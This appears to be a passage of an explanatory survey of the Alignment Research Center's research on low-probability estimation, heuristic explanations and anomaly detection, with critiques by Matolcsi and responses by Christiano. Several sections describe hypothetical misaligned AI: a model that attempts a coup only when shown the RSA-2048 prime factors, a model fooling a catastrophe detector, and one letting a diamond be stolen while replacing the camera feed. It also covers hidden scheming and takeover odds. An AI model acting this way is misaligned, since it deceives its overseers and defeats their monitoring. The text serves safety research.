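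Training can also fit a network to a faulty estimate instead of the real goal. In a toy example from Kuang and Lin, a model multiplies a standard normal input by a, so the output has variance a², but the estimator uses the incorrect formula 2a. If the target variance is 1, training settles on a = 1/2, where the formula gives 1 but the true variance is 1/4. Kuang and Lin use the example to argue that good training results do not prove that an estimate is accurate. If developers trained a model to minimise its estimated probability of catastrophe, the estimate could likewise fall much further than the true probability.

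The distillation experiment shows that mechanistic training can work on a very small network. Its loss contained no rare event, so it did not test the case where mechanistic training is most appealing.

### Structure, randomness and compression

For networks in which every layer is trained, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected to reduce the loss, and a part that still looks random. They take the idea from a theme in the work of the mathematician Terence Tao.

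For example, suppose a 256-by-256 weight matrix is the sum of a random matrix and a learned part that reads one combination of the previous layer's neurons and writes to one combination of the next layer's. The matrix has 65,536 entries, but 512 numbers are enough to describe the learned part. An estimator given those numbers as advice could track the learned combination precisely, whatever its distribution, and use ordinary cumulants for everything else. Real training is unlikely to separate the two parts so cleanly, and Wu and colleagues leave the details to future work.

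The advice would also have to change as the network trains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to update it slightly after every gradient step, so that it continues to identify the higher-order cumulants that matter. ARC has no general algorithm for this update. The closest thing to an example is the coefficient tables for a trained second layer, but ARC only believes that it could learn these during training.

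A more ambitious idea is to use a compression of the weights as the advice. The Alignment Research Center calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works on every program that is not efficiently compressible.
2. Given a compressible program, take its compressed version as advice, check that it rebuilds the original, and apply the first estimator to the compressed version.

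The hope is that any structure that could cause errors in the estimate also makes a shorter description possible. For example, a compressed description of the 100 identical copies would list their weights once, and an estimator working from that description would no longer treat the copies as independent.

Neither step is available yet. ARC's algorithm for random MLPs covers only one simple kind of program. ARC considers random RNNs a better test because they can in principle carry out any computation, but expects them to be much harder, since they reuse the same weights at every step. It is also unclear whether one could find a compression as quickly as training finds the weights.

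ARC has since said that the plan probably does not work quite as stated. A network could first scramble its weights with a function that is infeasible to reverse, then use the result. The structure that matters might be in the scrambled weights, so compressing the original weights would not reveal it.

Winer's more recent account for the Alignment Research Center keeps the idea of compression but makes it less definite. He considers AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine its weights, so a very short program can describe them. But that program would take as long to run as the original training. Winer suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

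He describes this part of the programme as full of "half-baked thoughts" and says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks solving good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag."

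## Doubts about scaling to large trained models

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for 15 months and left in January 2025 because he no longer believed in its research plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he puts the chance that the ambitious version of the plan succeeds at about 0% and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of that success at about 10%.

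Christiano divides the bet into two claims. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If some behaviour has none, the matching sampling principle is probably false. He gives less than even odds to the second claim, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour through training. If explanations exist but are too hard to find, only the "train and explain" version fails. Problems with real data, compute or the definition of a catastrophe would not make the principle false, but any of them could make it useless for aligning a large model.

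### Facts without an explanation

ARC takes its optimism about explanations from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to say why.

Matolcsi finds this plausible but doubtful, and the possible counterexample that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The conjecture says that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. The vast majority of mathematicians expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. In his view, ARC is now more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

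Nobody can settle such cases yet, because there is no formal language for writing explanations and measuring their length. ARC has therefore proposed a narrower claim that is precise enough that it could be disproved.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The claim appears in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* and concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. For such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, a hit is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros.

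With n = 10, there are about a million inputs to consider (2²⁰). If the circuit scrambles them like a random function, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so we expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of no hits at all is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have no hits for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

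ARC conjectures that every circuit without hits has some such reason, and that a computer could check it. More precisely, there is a checking algorithm that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and has two properties:

- For every circuit without hits, some advice of polynomial length makes the algorithm accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the algorithm could never accept a circuit that has hits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Roughly, NP = coNP means that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. ARC's version is much weaker because it allows the algorithm some mistakes.

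It has to tolerate them because some circuits avoid hits partly by luck. Suppose a circuit leaves its first ten bits alone and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 patterns now matter, so we expect one hit on average, and about 37% of such circuits have none. The only structure that advice can point out is that the first ten bits never change. The checking algorithm must accept this advice for the lucky circuits, so it will also accept the same advice for similar circuits that do have hits.

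Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every polynomial-time checking algorithm either rejects some circuits without hits or accepts too many random ones. A single circuit that nobody can explain would not be enough, because someone might still find an explanation. ARC says that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change its research direction. A proof is unlikely, since ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

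The matching sampling principle could survive a refutation of the conjecture, because the conjecture requires an answer in polynomial time, while the principle allows the estimator as much time as sampling takes. Sampling needs about 2ⁿ runs to distinguish a circuit with no hits from one with the usual rate of 1 in 2ⁿ. Even so, a refutation would remove much of the reason for believing that surprising behaviour always has a usable explanation.

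### Random networks that behave like random functions

A missing output is surprising only if the circuit's outputs are close to independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out which random neural networks meet this condition, so that one could state the conjecture for networks instead of circuits.

They follow the correlation k between a neuron's inputs when the network receives two different inputs, taken over the random choice of weights. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the correlation after one more layer is

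(a₀² + a₁²·k + (a₂²/2!)·k² + (a₃²/3!)·k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where σ is the activation function, z is standard normal, and a₀, a₁, a₂, … are the Hermite coefficients used in cumulant propagation. The a₀² term is there even when k is zero, so it creates correlation between unrelated inputs. It vanishes only if the activation function has an average of zero, which the ReLU does not (its average is 0.399).

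Suppose two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5. With the ReLU, the correlation rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers and eventually approaches 1, so outputs for different inputs grow alike in deep ReLU networks. If we subtract 0.399 from every ReLU output, the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and eventually approaches 0. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation between different inputs approaches 0 exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The shifted ReLU and tanh both meet this condition.

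For these networks, they propose a new unlikely property, which is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. They argue that if the no-coincidence conjecture is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models, but their theorem does not test the conjecture. The theorem also relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth. Plain ReLU networks, which ARC has used in most of its experiments, don't qualify.

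### Models that compute one-way functions

Multiplying two large primes appears to be a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, nobody has found the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. In a post on low probability estimation, Matolcsi recalls an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees those two primes and then attempts a coup. Nobody testing the AI can supply the primes that trigger the attempt, even though the AI can recognise them with a single multiplication.

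This does not refute the matching sampling principle. If the advice includes the multiplication check, an estimator can calculate, without knowing the primes, that random inputs almost never pass it. But Matolcsi argues that this probability is so small that training the AI to reduce it would probably leave the AI's plan intact. ARC wants its estimators to handle input distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "inputs that contain the correct primes", where the same behaviour would no longer be rare. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for doing this.

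Cryptography could also hide the explanation. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals more than its input–output behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that standard analysis would be hopeless on a network disguised this way. The original program would still explain the network, but only someone who watched the rewriting would have it. This is a large part of why ARC wants to watch training.

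An explaining algorithm that follows training also has the random seed, so scrambling the seed during training is not enough to make it fail. However, understanding what a training step changed may take far more work than making the change. Christiano is hopeful because mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. This is limited support, because some of those explanations took much longer to find than the phenomena did, and ARC needs to find its explanations with about as much compute as training uses.

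### Facts learned from data

Matolcsi's biggest worry is about what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The network doesn't contain the full reason, which lies in American history, so anyone explaining GPT-2 has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if they can also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, their explanation is worthless for safety.

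When Matolcsi left, ARC hoped to design a loss function that would make the explaining algorithm prioritize the most important things. He doubted this was possible. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two facts. If the loss function rewards deeper explanations, the explaining algorithm may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it gets to any deception in the model.

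A commenter replied that training already solves a similar problem, since nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find whatever improves performance, while the explaining algorithm would also have to uncover scheming, even when the scheming doesn't affect performance.

Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen. It accepts unexplained facts only about data. ARC also no longer has to choose which questions to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the network, is supposed to describe all the structure that training created, while the estimator handles unstructured details by running longer.

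Christiano wants to assume the simplest facts about the data that account for the model's performance. Stating that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

This plan is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised. If ARC fails to explain a network that does a purely computational task, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the network's behaviour an empirical regularity. But the plan is also more ambitious, and ARC has not yet produced such an explanation even for its 432-parameter model. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage with it.

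### Inputs known only from examples

Cumulant propagation starts from a formula for the input distribution, but for a chatbot there is only a large collection of past conversations. No one could calculate from the weights how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice.

The Alignment Research Center proposes assuming a general form for the distribution, fitting it to the examples, and calculating the average output from the fitted distribution. Suppose the network is a single ReLU and its inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but we don't know the mean. Averaging the outputs for T examples gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. If we instead use the examples to estimate the mean and apply the formula for the ReLU's average output, the error is about 0.25/T.

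The gain can be much larger for rare outputs. If the output is 1 when the input exceeds 4 and 0 otherwise, the same method reduces the squared error by a factor of about 1,800. But this relies on the inputs still following a normal distribution four standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains almost no points for checking this.

For text or images, the fitted distribution could be a generative model placed in front of the network, and the matching sampling principle covers this setup. However, the generative model has to learn from real data, so its own behaviour depends on empirical regularities that still have to be dealt with. After discussing this with Matolcsi, Hilton agreed that no realistic use of ARC's methods could avoid the issue.

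Even a full understanding of a model may leave out the correlations that matter. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts, assuming they are independent could make the estimate of how often the model misbehaves up to 25 million times too low. Unlike a correlation between neurons, the correlation between these properties comes from the prompts people write, so the weights may contain no trace of it.

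ARC answers that the estimator needs to know about such correlations only as well as the model does. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but thinks it gives up on predicting accidental failures, because a model probably doesn't know how often something will provoke it into misbehaving. He also never understood what it means for a model to "know" a probability that it isn't explicitly reasoning about.

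Models that use tools raise a similar problem because their success may depend on what a search engine returns. Christiano suggests that the estimator learn facts about the outside world by trying to predict them. It would aim to learn roughly the same facts as the model. ARC says it has spent very little time on real data, although it now sees a series of bounded technical questions where it previously had no approach.

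### From random networks to trained ones

Matolcsi compares ARC's research to building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team lays bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while another lays the road in New York by planning how to use explanations that nobody knows how to write. Progress on random networks advances the first team's work, but it gives little evidence about whether the two efforts will ever connect.

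ARC answers with a comparison to proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step leads to the next case. This explains why random networks are a sensible place to start. But an estimate can get slightly worse at every step, whereas a statement proved by induction is as true in the millionth case as in the first. If each training step increased the error by 0.001%, a million steps would multiply it by about 22,000.

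ARC therefore needs a way to update the explanation without letting errors build up. Its only detailed proposal is for networks with one trained layer. A researcher who helped develop ARC's algorithm for random MLPs has said that trained deep networks lack the near-Gaussian behaviour the algorithm relies on, and would like ARC to work on such networks as soon as possible.

Matolcsi says he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. He would also be impressed by success on a single task, such as finding the second-largest number, but would want to see the details before becoming much more optimistic. This seems a fair test, because a method that works on only one task may depend on insights people had to find by hand.

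Failing the test would not refute the matching sampling principle, since good advice might exist that no one knows how to find. But if the failures continued, there would be little reason to expect the principle to help with models billions of times larger.

### An explanation as large as the model

Christiano expects an explanation of a trillion-parameter model to have roughly a trillion parameters too. At best, building it would about double the compute needed for training, and the constant factor that ARC's conjecture doesn't specify could make the total much higher.

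Constant factors can also cancel an advantage that grows with size. Suppose an estimator beats sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, but each of its basic steps takes 10,000 times as long. It would break even only at a width of 10,000. At that width, a full table of third-order cumulants for one layer would contain a trillion numbers, as many as the whole model has parameters. The factorised algorithm avoids this table for random networks, but the structure that training adds may be harder to compress.

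Matolcsi points out that the explanation also has to begin with pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. Pre-training has traditionally used most of the compute, and at that stage nobody knows which later behaviour will matter. The explanation would have to be general enough to adapt later to any particular behaviour, such as the model appearing to act safely.

The plan would face an even simpler problem if a company came to ARC with a model that had already finished pre-training, because nobody would have built an explanation during training. Matolcsi believes ARC's position is that this could be fatal to its plans, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

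Developers might accept the extra cost if they had no other safe way to train more powerful models, which is the situation Christiano has in mind. But they would probably need to see the method work on a much smaller model first.

### Outcomes that only look good

The estimator calculates how often a catastrophe detector would raise the alarm. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and an accurate estimate of the alarm rate would then be falsely reassuring.

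Developers could build the detector from a weaker model that they trust and give it much more time to evaluate each action. This detector would be too slow to check every action in everyday use, but an estimator could predict its verdicts. Matolcsi notes that it is unclear how far extra time can make up for lower ability. He also asks whether many copies of the trusted model would remain trustworthy if they debated each other for a very long time.

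ARC's main hope is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag a good result that came about for the wrong reasons. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that we watch through cameras. Normally, we see a diamond on the screen because it is there. If the AI lets someone steal the diamond and replaces the video feed, we see the same picture for a different reason. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* says that this task and low probability estimation are the two ARC uses to make concrete what it means to have explained a model well enough.

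This works only if the explanation is detailed. "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the picture equally well in both cases. But we explain much of the world this way. We expect a shop to have food on its shelves because its employees are fairly competent and stocking shelves is their job, even if we don't know where the food comes from. Matolcsi never found out how ARC would decide when such an explanation is acceptable.

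Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, says that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set the problem aside until it understands why models perform well.

He thinks the most neglected part of ARC's work is deciding what to align a model to. He would prefer an AI that keeps its users safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. Training would then have to reward the AI for improving the world rather than for persuading its users that it had. The matching sampling principle doesn't help with this decision, because it applies only once someone has chosen what to estimate.

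### ARC's odds in 2026

Winer lists four ingredients that ARC needs, plus anomaly detection as an optional fifth: estimators for many kinds of networks, tools that turn learned structure into advice, a way to handle real data, and something to align to. ARC has working algorithms only for the estimators, and these are mostly for random networks.

Christiano gives about a 10% chance to a demanding version of success. ARC would have to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real data, and answer questions it could not answer by sampling. It would also have to do this before AI systems are capable enough to make its own researchers obsolete.

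He sees the work as a backup in case existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single alternative. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

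When a commenter questioned these figures, Christiano replied that existing methods could probably be enough in principle, but that a takeover might happen anyway because developers applied them badly. Improving how developers use those methods might then do more good than looking for a replacement. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on ARC's project.

These numbers have had little independent assessment. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey of AI safety research, describes the goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on it. The most detailed criticism comes from Matolcsi, and ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to anyone who wants to understand the objections.

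In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi concludes that either ARC's research direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstands some of the basics after more than a year of trying to understand them. He still sees a decent chance that the research will produce a useful technique along the way. But he wrote his criticism before most of the work on matching sampling, and he has not assessed the later work. Christiano believes ARC's claims are now specific enough that, if they are wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
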